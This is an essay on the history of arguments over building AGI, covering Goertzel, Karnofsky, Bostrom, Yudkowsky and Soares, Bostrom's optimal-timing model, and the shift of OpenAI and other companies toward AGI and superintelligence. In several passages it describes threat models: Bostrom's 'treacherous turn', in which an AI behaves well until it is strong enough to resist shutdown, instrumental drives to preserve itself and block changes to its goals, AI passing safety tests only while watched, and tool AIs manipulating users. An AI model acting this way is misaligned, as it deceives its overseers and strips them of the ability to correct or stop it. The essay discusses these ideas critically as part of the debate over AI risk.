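Ben Goertzel, an AGI researcher, had held the title of director of research at the institute, which had helped to fund his OpenCog project. In 2010, after its supporters told him that his work could kill everyone, he wrote a critique, which IEET, a think tank on emerging technology, carries on its site. He complained that nobody had set out the institute's argument clearly, so he had to put it together himself. In brief, it runs:

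1. Capability does not bring good values.
2. A system that improves itself may leave people no second chance.
3. Making AGI safe is harder than making it capable.
4. Therefore people must solve safety before they build AGI.

The claim about values rests on an idea Bostrom later named the "orthogonality thesis", that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. Goertzel found it plausible that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would not care about people. He thought a very intelligent being might still come to feel connected to other minds, though he was no surer of this than of the opposite. A better objection is that developers choose how to train their models rather than picking minds at random, and a model trained on human writing learns a great deal about what people value. But it is possible to know what people value without caring about it, as con artists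 do.

The fear of having no second chance came from what Yudkowsky and others called a "hard takeoff", an intelligence explosion too fast for anyone to step in. Engineers usually learn from their failures, but nobody would survive to learn from this one. The economist Robin Hanson disputed the idea in a long debate with Yudkowsky in 2008, which they later published as a book. Hanson expected progress to come from many small innovations spread across many organisations, so that no single project would leap far ahead. Goertzel thought a hard takeoff possible, but only after a machine had plainly reached the level of a very intelligent person, and he expected progress to that level to be gradual.

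Events so far have favoured Hanson and Goertzel. AI has improved over years and in public, several companies have stayed close to one another in capability, and researchers have been able to study each generation of models. This doesn't settle the matter, because the premise is about what happens once machines do the research. Slow progress could also leave no second chance if people came to depend on systems they could no longer overrule.

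Goertzel was in one way more pessimistic about safety than the institute, because he doubted that anyone could ever prove an AGI safe. A proof about a real machine would rest on current physics, which scientists may revise, and nobody knows how to turn "friendliness" into a precise mathematical goal. He also suspected that any general intelligence that was feasible to build would be somewhat unpredictable. He proposed building simple systems first, such as "artificial toddlers" and robot maids, and studying their behavior. People could then decide together whether to go on, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to guard against anything worse.

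If Goertzel was right about proof, a halt that lasts until someone finds a proof will never end, and the institute's position amounts to refusing ever to build the machine. But the lack of a proof doesn't make the machine safer. A halt that ended when a system passed agreed tests would avoid his objection, as long as the system couldn't pass them by behaving well only while people were watching.

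Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought the institute had overlooked an easier kind of AI. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a LessWrong post that reproduces part of his 2012 critique, gives the example of Google Maps, which plans routes better than he could but has no goal of its own. *Tools versus agents* quotes his definitions. A "tool" works out which action would best achieve an aim and reports it to the user, along with its likely effects and the alternatives, whereas an "agent" carries out the action itself. If someone asked a tool how to prevent human suffering and it suggested killing everyone, the user could ignore the suggestion.

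Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* argued that building AI as a tool would not remove the hard part of making it safe. A driver can check a route at a glance, but nobody could check every consequence of a plan for curing cancer. The tool would have to select which consequences to mention, and doing that well would require an accurate model of what people care about. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* adds that a tool's answers might manipulate its users, and argues that agents will beat tools commercially because they are more useful. Gwern has been right about the commercial prediction, since the leading companies now sell agents.

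Agents have succeeded commercially, but there may be other ways to build powerful AI. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) questioned the habit of picturing superintelligence as a single mind pursuing a goal, and suggested that it could consist of many AI services that each do a limited job. This is a stronger version of Karnofsky's idea because it doesn't need a person to approve every step, but companies would have to choose it over something easier to sell. In 2016, Karnofsky announced that he now considered the risks of AI far more important than he had in 2012.

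Goertzel also objected to the conclusion that safety must come first. He wrote, half jokingly, that because AGI could cure diseases, people who held it back out of speculative fear were "killing my grandma". Sixteen years later, Bostrom formulated the same objection in equations.

### Bostrom and the order of inventions

In a 2002 paper on existential risks (those that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects), Bostrom, unlike Joy, doubted that people could permanently give up a useful technology. He argued that as long as research continues, someone will eventually invent nearly everything that can be invented, but people can still influence the order. He proposed slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them, a policy he called "differential technological development." With AI, this means getting research on control ahead of research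 on capability, so delaying AGI does little good unless people use the extra time to work on safety.

The policy is hard to follow when the same work advances both protective and dangerous technology. Researchers concerned with safety did much of the early work on training models from people's ratings of their answers. The method made language models better behaved but also good enough to sell to hundreds of millions of people, so anyone who funded it for protection also sped up the dangerous technology.

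Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which Elon Musk and Sam Altman recommended before they founded OpenAI, contains the careful argument that Goertzel had been unable to find. Bostrom added to the orthogonality thesis the claim that a machine with almost any goal would have reason to keep itself running, gather resources and stop people from changing the goal. He also described a "treacherous turn", in which a weak AI has reason to behave well whatever its goals are, because people would otherwise shut it down, and has reason to act on its real goals only once it is too strong for people to stop. If so, good behavior in Goertzel's toddler-level AIs would be little evidence of how adult-level ones would behave.

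Bostrom did not call for a ban. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* quotes his comparison of humanity to "small children playing with a bomb". In *Superintelligence*, he added that a sensible child would put the bomb down and find an adult, but that there are many children, each with a trigger, and almost no chance that all of them would be sensible. He wanted more people to work on the control problem before an intelligence explosion.

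### The price of waiting

Bostrom had already argued in "Astronomical Waste" (2003) that if future people count as much as living ones, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years, because extinction would prevent all future lives. He also considered the "person-affecting" view that only people who exist now or will exist anyway matter. That view gives a reason to want speed as well as safety, because people now alive may die before the benefits arrive.

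In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom worked out the person-affecting view in detail. He compared building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and he assumed that a superintelligence could stop ageing.

His simplest model offers a choice between building it now and never building it. Without it, people have on average 40 years left. With it, he assumed, they would have the yearly death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for as long as they lived, or about 1,400 years on average. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone at once, building it raises life expectancy when

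(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any *x* below about 97%.

He then allowed for waiting. Let *m*₀ be today's death rate (1/40 a year), *m*₁ the rate after success (1/1,400), *p*₀ the risk of catastrophe if people launch now, and *r* the rate at which safety research reduces that risk. The launch time that gives living people the most years is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

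or zero if the formula gives a negative number. Roughly speaking, another year's wait is worthwhile only if it saves more people from a failed launch than will die of other causes during that year. Putting some values into the formula gives these results:

| Risk if launched now | Yearly fall in risk | Best wait | Risk of killing everyone at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 19% |
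| 50% | 10% | 9 years | 19% |
| 50% | 50% | 4 years | 3% |
| 50% | 1% | None | 50% |
| 80% | 1% | 14 years | 69% |

When safety research is slow, the model favours launching even at a very high risk, because waiting saves few people. It doesn't count the lives of the next generation.

Bostrom then made the model more realistic. Caring less about the distant future usually lengthens the wait, and so does being reluctant to gamble with one's life. Expecting a much better life afterwards shortens it. He also thought safety research would go fastest once developers had an AGI to study but had not yet released it, so a pause would do the most good then. He summed this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", with the pause typically lasting between a few months and a few years.

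The surgery comparison leaves out consent. A patient chooses an operation and risks only their own life, while the people who launch a superintelligence would be choosing for everyone. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, one critic said that its moral framework determines the answer before the modelling begins, because if only the living count and only AI can save them from ageing, they should obviously gamble. Others pointed out that many people want their children to outlive them and humanity to carry on, and that an AI could leave people in a state worse than death. Another asked why Bostrom had not estimated the chance that ordinary medicine would extend life first. Bostrom agreed that such progress would justify a longer wait.

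Some readers think Bostrom has changed sides. Futurism's *Matrix Math* reported that he seemed to be changing his position and now called himself a "fretful optimist". The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, read Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI and called that position abhorrent.

Bostrom's emphasis appears to have changed far more than his position. His 2014 book has a section headed "The person-affecting perspective favors speed". In the LessWrong discussion, he wrote that he would not endorse that perspective all things considered. In his preface to the paper there, he said he had also planned to analyse what timing would minimise existential risk, but had set that work aside and might never do it. He has also long thought that never building superintelligence would be a disaster, because it would waste most of what humanity could become.

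Still, Bostrom chose to publish the half of the analysis that favours speed, and "swift to harbor" goes further in favour of speed than anything in his 2014 book, which argued that a later arrival would leave more time to solve the control problem. He says the models don't by themselves support any policy. One LessWrong critic predicted that people would quote the paper in favour of acceleration anyway. Clark (2026), one of Anthropic's founders, summarised the paper in his newsletter, *Import AI 445*, under a heading that ended "so we should go for it".

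### From research to a treaty

Around 2010, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues wrote in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that a treaty restricting AI would be hard to enforce, and that they preferred to work on building safe AI. For the next decade, researchers at Yudkowsky's institute mostly studied the mathematics of reliable reasoning and decision-making. In 2020 they reported that the main line of research they had begun in 2017 had largely failed.

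In March 2023, after an open letter called for a six-month pause, Yudkowsky wrote in Time that six months was far too little. According to his biography on Kris Yotam's wiki, he called for a total halt to AI development under international agreements. He wanted governments to be willing to destroy an illegal data centre by airstrike. In January 2024 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute announced that its priority was now to persuade governments to agree on a halt, because it no longer expected safety research to succeed in time.

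This was Yudkowsky's second reversal, and it differed from the first. In 2002 he changed his mind about whether a superintelligence would be good. By 2023 he had given up hope that anyone would learn to make one safe before someone built it. He still thought a treaty would be hard to enforce, but he saw no easier option left.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the institute's president, made the case to the public in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that developers grow AI systems through training rather than designing them, so they can't choose what the systems will end up wanting. Evolution shaped people to seek energy-rich food, but people invented sweeteners with no calories. Similarly, an AI trained to be helpful might come to want something that only resembled helpfulness during training. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that a superintelligence with such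 wants would have no use for people and could defeat them. Developers would also have to get its wants right the first time, because their earlier experience would come only from systems too weak to take over.

They propose a global ban on building more advanced AI, on unmonitored computing power and on research into better algorithms. They suggest that nobody should own more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Bostrom notes that the proposed treaty has no end date, although the two seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, perhaps with the help of genetically enhanced geniuses. The ban is therefore conditional, but people alive today could hardly distinguish it from a permanent one.

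Bostrom replies to the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". But if nobody builds it, each person dies while humanity goes on, and only someone who gives no weight to future people can treat that as a loss equal to human extinction.

Clara Collier, the editor of the magazine Asterisk, questioned whether there would be only one try. In her 2025 review she argued that the case depends on a sudden leap in ability, an idea the institute used to defend at length but the book hardly defends. If AI improves in steps, people can learn from the failures of weaker systems. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a system able to take over would be so different from weaker ones that the lessons would fail when they matter most. Neither side can test this safely, but Yudkowsky and Soares bear more of the burden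 of proof because they claim near certainty.

The philosopher William MacAskill thought the comparison with evolution was poor because AI developers can inspect a system's internals and test it in unusual situations before releasing it, neither of which was possible in evolution. He also objected that an AI with somewhat wrong values would not necessarily try to seize power. Both points lower the odds of disaster, but neither brings them near zero, so a reader could accept both and still want a halt.

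Yudkowsky's record is another reason to doubt his certainty. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), the researcher Ben Garfinkel argued that Yudkowsky had made a dramatic and seemingly overconfident prediction at each stage of his career. In 2000, for example, he thought nanotechnology might soon kill everyone. But a poor forecaster can still make a good argument, and the argument for a halt holds at much lower odds than Yudkowsky's, just as few people would board a plane with a one in ten chance of crashing.

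The hardest practical question is whether a halt could be enforced without doing great harm. Bostrom warns that a loose agreement would leave AI to the least cooperative states and to secret programmes, while a strict one might become permanent or need a worldwide system of control. He adds that if chips and algorithms kept improving during a pause, AI might leap ahead when it ended. Yudkowsky's own plan from 2000, which included offshore backups, anonymous programmers and a possible move to China, shows how a project might try to evade inspectors. Large data centres are much easier to find, but better algorithms would let people do the same work with fewer chips. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want to ban research on algorithms too, though a few people can do much of it on a whiteboard.

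## How AGI became a declared goal

When Yudkowsky set out in 2000 to build a superintelligence, very few academics were trying to build a machine with general intelligence of any kind, and those who were had reason to keep quiet about it. By 2025, some of the world's largest companies had declared AGI their goal, and several had then changed their stated goal to superintelligence.

### The retreat to narrow problems

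AI research began with the aim of building general intelligence. The scientists who proposed the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, where AI got its name, conjectured that a machine could simulate every aspect of learning and intelligence. They and their successors promised quick results and failed to deliver them. Governments cut funding in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, after which some researchers avoided even the phrase "artificial intelligence".

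IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* recounts that researchers made far more progress on single tasks, such as chess and medical diagnosis, than on general intelligence. Many had hoped to learn how intelligence works in general by solving a hard enough task, and chess was the favourite candidate. It disappointed them because IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 largely by searching through an enormous number of moves, which is little help with most other problems.

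The retreat was reasonable, because narrow problems gave results that people could measure and sell, but it also made the larger aim of human-level AI slightly disreputable. In 2005 Nils Nilsson, a veteran Stanford researcher, titled an article on the subject "Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!" He proposed measuring progress by the share of human jobs that a machine could do, which is close to the definition of AGI that OpenAI adopted in 2018.

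### A new name for the old aim

Around 2002, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on how to build AI with broad abilities at or above the human level. Their working title was "Real AI". Goertzel knew this would annoy people, since narrow AI is real too, so he emailed friends for a better title. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Peter Voss, an entrepreneur who wrote a chapter for the book, also counts himself among the term's inventors. Goertzel's circle used the term for something they hoped to build, but later learned that Mark Gubrud had coined it in 1997 to describe a danger.

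Ray Kurzweil was already calling such machines "strong AI". In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel gives two reasons for rejecting that name. It implied that other people's systems were weak, which was rude and, for Deep Blue at chess, untrue. Philosophers also used "strong AI" for the claim that a machine which behaves as if it has a mind has one. "AGI" had the advantage of recalling the "g factor", the general ability that psychologists try to measure with IQ tests. Goertzel did not much like "AGI" either, because he thought that no real intelligence is completely general and that nobody has a clear idea of what "intelligence" means.

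Goertzel recalled in MIRI's *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013) that the reaction was generally positive. To fill the book, he had to find people who were doing relevant research and would contribute to a volume with that focus, so the project helped assemble a small community as well as name it. Goertzel (2007) complained of "distressingly little research" on AGI, which he attributed to its difficulty, but noted that mainstream AI conferences had started to hold workshops on "human level intelligence", a phrase with fewer unwelcome associations. A series of AGI conferences began in 2008.

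### What leading researchers thought in 2009 and 2015

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, convened a panel on the long-term future of AI. AAAI described the panel's remit as including the prospect that machines would match or surpass human intelligence. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, almost all of them prominent AI researchers, and does not include Goertzel, Yudkowsky or Bostrom.

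Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported that the panel's members were sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion and about people losing control of intelligent systems on a large scale. One subgroup suggested telling the public about the "low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. The interim report offers little of that explanation, beyond remarking that AI researchers found the pace of progress somewhat disappointing. Some members still wanted more work on what an intelligence explosion would be and how likely it was, and members generally supported research on verifying how complex systems behave.

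The panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had gathered in 1975 to discuss the risks of altering genes. Horvitz and Selman chose the place partly for that association, but they stressed that the biologists had met during a moratorium on their own experiments. Horvitz and Selman saw nothing in AI that called for such urgency.

Bart Selman, the Cornell computer scientist who chaired the panel with Horvitz, later recalled in the slides for a talk, *Intelligence Explosion*, that in 2009 the warnings came from outside the field and seemed "too alarmist". Five years later a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently, mainly because machines had begun to see and hear. Deep learning, which trains large networks of simple units on a great deal of data, made this possible. Its core ideas dated from the mid-1980s, and Selman noted that nobody had predicted its success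 and that many researchers had moved away from it. The panel was right that the AI of 2009 threatened nobody, but its members were much too confident about the future, given how little they could foresee of the next five years.

Andrew Ng, another member of the panel, gave the best-known version of the sceptical view in a February 2015 interview, which survives as Splinter's *The case against killer robots*. Ng had taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google before moving to Baidu, a Chinese search company. He compared preventing AI from turning evil to "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". He granted that people might one day die from overcrowding and pollution on Mars, but he did not see how anyone could usefully work on that yet. He said AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, but he worried more about jobs.

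Ng had a technical reason for thinking human-level AI was far off. Translation programs had been trained on more text than a person could read in a lifetime and still translated worse than people, so he concluded that researchers would need significantly different algorithms. Language models have since become very good translators after training on even more text. He was right that machines learn less efficiently than people, but this has limited them far less than he expected.

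Ng and the panel thought AGI was remote, and neither argued that people should build it. Ng told Stanford News' *Stanford's Robot Makers* that almost all recent projects were about specialised tasks. The belief that nobody was building AGI had no bearing on whether anyone should, but in practice it made the moral question seem pointless. A researcher who would have been appalled by a serious attempt had none to object to, and could spend the time on privacy or unemployment instead. The field's long silence is therefore poor evidence that its members approved of AGI. Likewise, a researcher who first spoke against AGI in 2023 may have held the same values all along and changed only their estimate of how soon it would arrive.

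The factual claim was already going out of date when Ng made his remark. DeepMind had been working on general intelligence since 2010, and Google had bought it early in 2014, about a year before his interview. Distance alone was also never a sufficient reason to wait, because making AGI safe might take longer than building it, as Legg had told Yudkowsky in 2008. In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell suggested a different comparison with Mars, in which humanity is already preparing to move there and nobody has considered what people will breathe when they arrive.

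### OpenAI's changing mission

DeepMind was probably the first well-funded company to adopt AGI as a goal. Legg later recalled that building the world's first AGI was on the front page of its 2010 business plan. In public, the founders preferred to say they wanted to "solve intelligence", which sounds more scientific and doesn't commit them to building a particular machine.

OpenAI's founders also began cautiously. OpenAI (2015) announced a plan to "advance digital intelligence in the way that is most likely to benefit humanity". The announcement does not use the term "AGI", but Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, who wrote it, expected AI eventually to "reach human performance on virtually every intellectual task". They thought that there should then be a leading institution that would put everyone's interests above its own. They did not promise that OpenAI would build such a system itself.

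The word "safely" has since disappeared from OpenAI's 2015 announcement. The founders wrote that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely", according to the copy in Conn (2015), *OpenAI Announced*. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same words a day later. On OpenAI's site, the sentence now ends "as possible". The edit may only have been meant to fix an awkward phrase, but the page still carries its 2015 date, so anyone tracing the company's views from it alone would get the original wording wrong.

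OpenAI soon became much more direct. On an undated copy of its About page, from when it had 60 staff (probably around 2017), the mission is to "build safe AGI". The charter of April 2018 changed the mission to ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity". OpenAI would try to build AGI directly, but would also consider the mission fulfilled if its work helped others to do so. It even promised to stop competing with a safer project that was close to AGI. Reporters mostly noticed the ambition. The Next Web wrote in *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) that "OpenAI is all-in on AGI".

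In March 2019, when OpenAI created a profit-making arm to raise money for the work, Brockman and Sutskever quoted the Dartmouth conjecture in *The OpenAI Mission* and presented AGI as a return to the field's founding vision. The claim is partly right, because the Dartmouth group did want general intelligence, although they did not define it by economically valuable work.

The tax returns of OpenAI's non-profit organisation provide a more formal record. Each has to describe the organisation's mission, and the American tax authority can use the description to judge whether it still deserves its exemption. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, compared the returns for 2016 to 2024:

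- The return for 2018 dropped a sentence about building AI "as part of a larger community" and sharing plans openly.
- The return for 2021 replaced "digital intelligence" with "general-purpose artificial intelligence". OpenAI had wanted to help the world build safe AI, and now it would develop and deploy safe AI itself.
- The return for 2022 added the word "safely" before "benefits humanity".
- The return for 2024 replaced almost everything with one sentence, that the mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. References to safety, and to being free of the need to make money, both disappeared.

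The term "AGI" first appeared in OpenAI's tax returns six years after it appeared in the charter. The last change to the mission statement in those returns, which removed the word "safely", attracted the most attention because the public saw it in November 2025, just after OpenAI had restructured its business and given investors a larger stake. Gioino (2026) reported in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that every earlier return had contained "safely". The texts reproduced in the article show that word only for 2022 and 2023, although all the earlier returns referred to "safe" AI. The texts also show five changes rather than six. Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor at Tufts University who drew attention to the deletion, thinks it will be hard to hold OpenAI's boards accountable for safety when neither mission mentions it. OpenAI replied that the words had changed "to serve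 the same goal".

Ebrahim is right about accountability. But the deletion is weak evidence that OpenAI had changed its mind in 2025, because the new sentence is essentially the mission from its 2018 charter, and OpenAI was also promising a good deal of safety research then.

### Other companies and the next goal

Other companies named AGI as a goal later. Meta, which owns Facebook, had run a large AI laboratory since 2013, but its chief scientist, Yann LeCun, disliked the term AGI. In January 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, announced that Meta's long-term vision was to "build general intelligence" and share it widely. He told The Verge that Meta needed general intelligence for the products it wanted to make, and that he had no one-sentence definition of it.

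Microsoft invested a billion dollars in OpenAI in 2019 to support work towards AGI, though it has never put AGI in its own corporate mission. Its contract with OpenAI kept it from pursuing AGI on its own until the two companies renegotiated in October 2025. In China, DeepSeek has used the slogan "Unravel the mystery of AGI with curiosity" since soon after its founding in 2023, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors in February 2025 that AGI was the company's primary objective in AI.

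Anthropic is an exception. Its stated mission is to help the world pass safely through the transition to "transformative AI", and Dario Amodei prefers the phrase "powerful AI" because he finds "AGI" vague and overhyped. Anthropic nevertheless competes with OpenAI to build much the same systems, so readers can infer little about what a company is building from the absence of "AGI" in its mission statement.

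Almost as soon as AGI had become a respectable aim, companies began to replace it with superintelligence. Sutskever's new company, founded in June 2024, aimed to build only superintelligence. Sam Altman wrote in January 2025 that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI and was beginning to aim beyond it. Zuckerberg promised superintelligence for everyone that July. Wu called AGI only a starting point in September, and Microsoft formed a superintelligence team in November.

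| Date | Organisation | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | DeepMind, business plan as Legg recalls it | Build the world's first AGI |
| December 2015 | OpenAI, launch announcement | "advance digital intelligence" |
| About 2017 | OpenAI, About page | "build safe AGI" |
| April 2018 | OpenAI, charter | Ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity" |
| 2023 | DeepSeek, slogan | "Unravel the mystery of AGI with curiosity" |
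| January 2024 | Meta, Zuckerberg's announcement | "build general intelligence" |
| June 2024 | Safe Superintelligence, launch | "a safe superintelligence" |
| July 2025 | Meta, Zuckerberg's letter | "personal superintelligence" for everyone |
| November 2025 | Microsoft, launch of its new team | "humanist superintelligence" |
| June 2026 | OpenAI, company plan | An automated AI researcher and "a personal AGI" for everyone |

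OpenAI has also adopted a narrower goal. In October 2025 Altman said the company aimed to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and would define what that meant "rather than satisfy everyone with a definition for AGI", quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*. The company's documents also put less emphasis on AGI. The 2018 charter mentions it twelve times. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) is more than twice as long but mentions it only twice. One of those mentions, however, is the unchanged mission. Euronews (2026) concluded that AGI had become just one part of OpenAI's wider business.

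The meaning of AGI has also shifted. The charter treats it as an event that the world needs time to prepare for. Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, promise in *Built for broad benefit* (2026) to give everyone on Earth "a personal AGI", which makes AGI sound like a product. The first goal on their list is the automated researcher, and they expect AI that does AI research to determine the pace of progress within a few years.

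In September 2026 OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached the first stage, an automated "research intern" that does well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 working days of AI effort for each day of human work. People still chose the priorities, and they had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. According to Fortune (2026), the full automated researcher could set its own research questions.

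Willison (2026) joked that recursive self-improvement was OpenAI's "new AGI". OpenAI has in fact made a goal of recursive self-improvement, the step that worried many of the people who warned about AGI. The company admits that it doesn't know how to reach full self-improvement safely, and says that wanting useful automated research does not commit it to rapid self-improvement. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, OpenAI called it imperative to keep building smarter AI but proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". Altman said these limits could rise as people became more confident in safety measures, according to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*.

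### Is AGI the wrong goal?

Some researchers object to AGI as a goal, whether or not it would be dangerous. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) make the fullest case in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*. They describe six traps that make it harder to choose good research goals, and argue that talk of AGI makes each of them worse. Two of the sixteen authors are Google employees.

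| Trap | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Illusion of consensus | People share a word and assume they share a goal. | News reports that repeat claims about AGI without asking what it means |
| Supercharging bad science | Vague concepts lead to claims that nobody can properly test. | Crediting a model with "imagination" because it links objects to their visual context |
| Presuming value-neutrality | Researchers treat a choice of values as a technical matter. | Legg's attempt, with Marcus Hutter, to define a universal measure of intelligence |
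| Goal lottery | Money, fashion or luck selects the goal. | Chasing top scores on tests that poorly reflect real use |
| Generality debt | Developers rely on a system's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for. | Papers that depend on "generality" and never define it |
| Normalized exclusion | The people affected, and experts in other fields, have no say. | Claims that AI can replace professionals, made without consulting them |

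The illusion of consensus is the best supported of these. In September 2026 Brockman and Huang could announce that AGI had arrived, and others could deny it, without anyone having agreed on a test. The complaint about bad science is harder to assess. Machine learning researchers also chase benchmarks and test their ideas loosely in work unrelated to AGI, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept that these problems are older and more widespread. They give plausible reasons why pursuing AGI would make them worse, but they don't compare AGI research with other research, so the size of the effect is unknown.

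In discussing the goal lottery, they note that researchers neglected deep learning for decades, for reasons that proved mistaken, while companies invested in expert systems, which are programs built from hand-written rules. This shows the danger of a whole field following one fashion, as AI research may now be doing with AGI. But it also shows that sensible-looking judgements about which goals are realistic can exclude the approach that works.

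Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that researchers name specific goals, pursue many of them at once by different routes, and let more communities and disciplines help choose them. They would spread computing power more evenly among these goals, but accept that an emergency such as climate change might need a unifying one. They also think that because AGI is vague, interested parties can use it to promise utopia or predict catastrophe, and then ask for more power and resources. This criticism applies to some people who issue warnings as well as to the companies.

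Researchers could keep AGI as a goal but define it better, as a Google DeepMind group led by Meredith Ringel Morris tried to do in 2023 with a scale of levels modelled on those for car automation. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues praise the attempt and concede that they can't rule out a version of AGI that avoids the traps they describe. They still think people want AGI as a goal largely because it offers one grand vision for the whole field, which conflicts with having many specific aims. They also think the word has become too closely associated with hype for careful definitions to fix that.

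Another reply is that a goal can organise research without being precise. The Dartmouth conjecture was at least as loose as any definition of AGI, and it started a discipline. Goertzel thought his own term was flawed, yet it helped scattered researchers find one another. The search for general methods has also produced models trained on broad data that now outperform many systems designed for a single purpose. But DeepMind's most celebrated scientific result, AlphaFold, came from work on a specific problem with a clear measure of success. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, and it won two of its creators a share of a Nobel Prize in 2024. An organisation devoted to AGI paid for it, so it is evidence for the value of a loosely defined goal as well as a narrow one.

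A loosely defined goal works much less well when something depends on whether anyone has reached it. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed in 2023 that OpenAI would count as having achieved AGI only when its systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out that this is far from the charter's definition. The companies needed a figure because their contract gave them different rights after AGI, and "outperform humans at most economically valuable work" would have been very hard to litigate. A promise to slow down before reaching AGI would need an equally definite test.

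The automated researcher partly meets the demand for specific goals, since outsiders could in principle check whether a system had planned and completed a research project. It would meet few of the other demands. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want researchers to start from what people need and to let those people help decide, but a machine that improves AI first benefits the company that wants to build more AI.

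## The argument for building it before someone else does

Many of the people who made AGI a company goal thought it might kill everyone. They went ahead because they expected someone to build it anyway and thought it should be someone careful. This argument helped start OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, each of which had founders who distrusted an existing company.

### DeepMind and Musk

Shane Legg ended his 2008 doctoral thesis, on machine superintelligence, by urging people to prepare for such machines in time to avert disaster. Two years later he founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. In a 2011 interview on LessWrong he called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered disease close behind, and gave even odds that human-level AI would arrive by 2028. Asked how likely badly made AI was to cause human extinction just after reaching human level, he answered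 "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" and said he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. He told TIME that he would often bring up AGI and its risks to see how people reacted, because many found the subject "completely bonkers".

In the same interview, Legg said he would not put safety first because he saw "a chicken and egg issue". Researchers did not agree on what intelligence is or how a human-level machine would work, so they could hardly say how to make one safe. This argument for building in order to learn doesn't depend on beating anyone, and DeepMind had few serious rivals in 2010. Legg also thought too few people took the risk seriously, but he worried that once they did, large companies or governments might "secretly panic" and begin an arms race.

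Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for about $500 million and agreed to set up a board to review the safety and ethics of its AI, according to NZEdge's *Computers Number One Risk to Humanity Says NZ Scientist*. Google never made the members' names public. The agreement did not reassure Elon Musk, who told CNBC that June that he had invested in DeepMind mainly to keep an eye on AI. In August he wrote on Twitter that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and in October he told an audience at MIT that developing it was like "summoning the demon". He also gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute to pass on to researchers studying the risks, according to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015). By Musk's account, he was most alarmed by his friend Larry Page, who then ran Google. Page looked forward to a future in which machines might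 outcompete people, and called Musk a "speciesist" for objecting.

### Altman's posts and his email

In February 2015, Sam Altman, then president of the start-up funder Y Combinator, wrote in *Machine intelligence, part 1* that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" (Altman, 2015). Like Bostrom, he thought it might wipe people out without being evil, much as people wash their hands without wishing bacteria any harm. He said it was "sloppy, dangerous thinking" to admit the danger but dismiss it as remote.

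Altman proposed a remedy in the first week of March, to judge from Dataconomy's *Y Combinator's Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon* (2015). In *Machine intelligence, part 2*, he called for pacing the work and asked every government to regulate it. Companies would periodically show regulators what their systems could do. Beyond a certain point, they might have to work only on computers cut off from any network, and have a person approve each round of self-improvement. He doubted that such rules would stop anything except accidents, but thought them worth trying. He also wanted public money for safety research. Some people feared that rules would let another country get there first, but he replied that American companies had too large a lead for "a little bit of regulation" to matter. He thanked several people for reading drafts, "especially" Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic.

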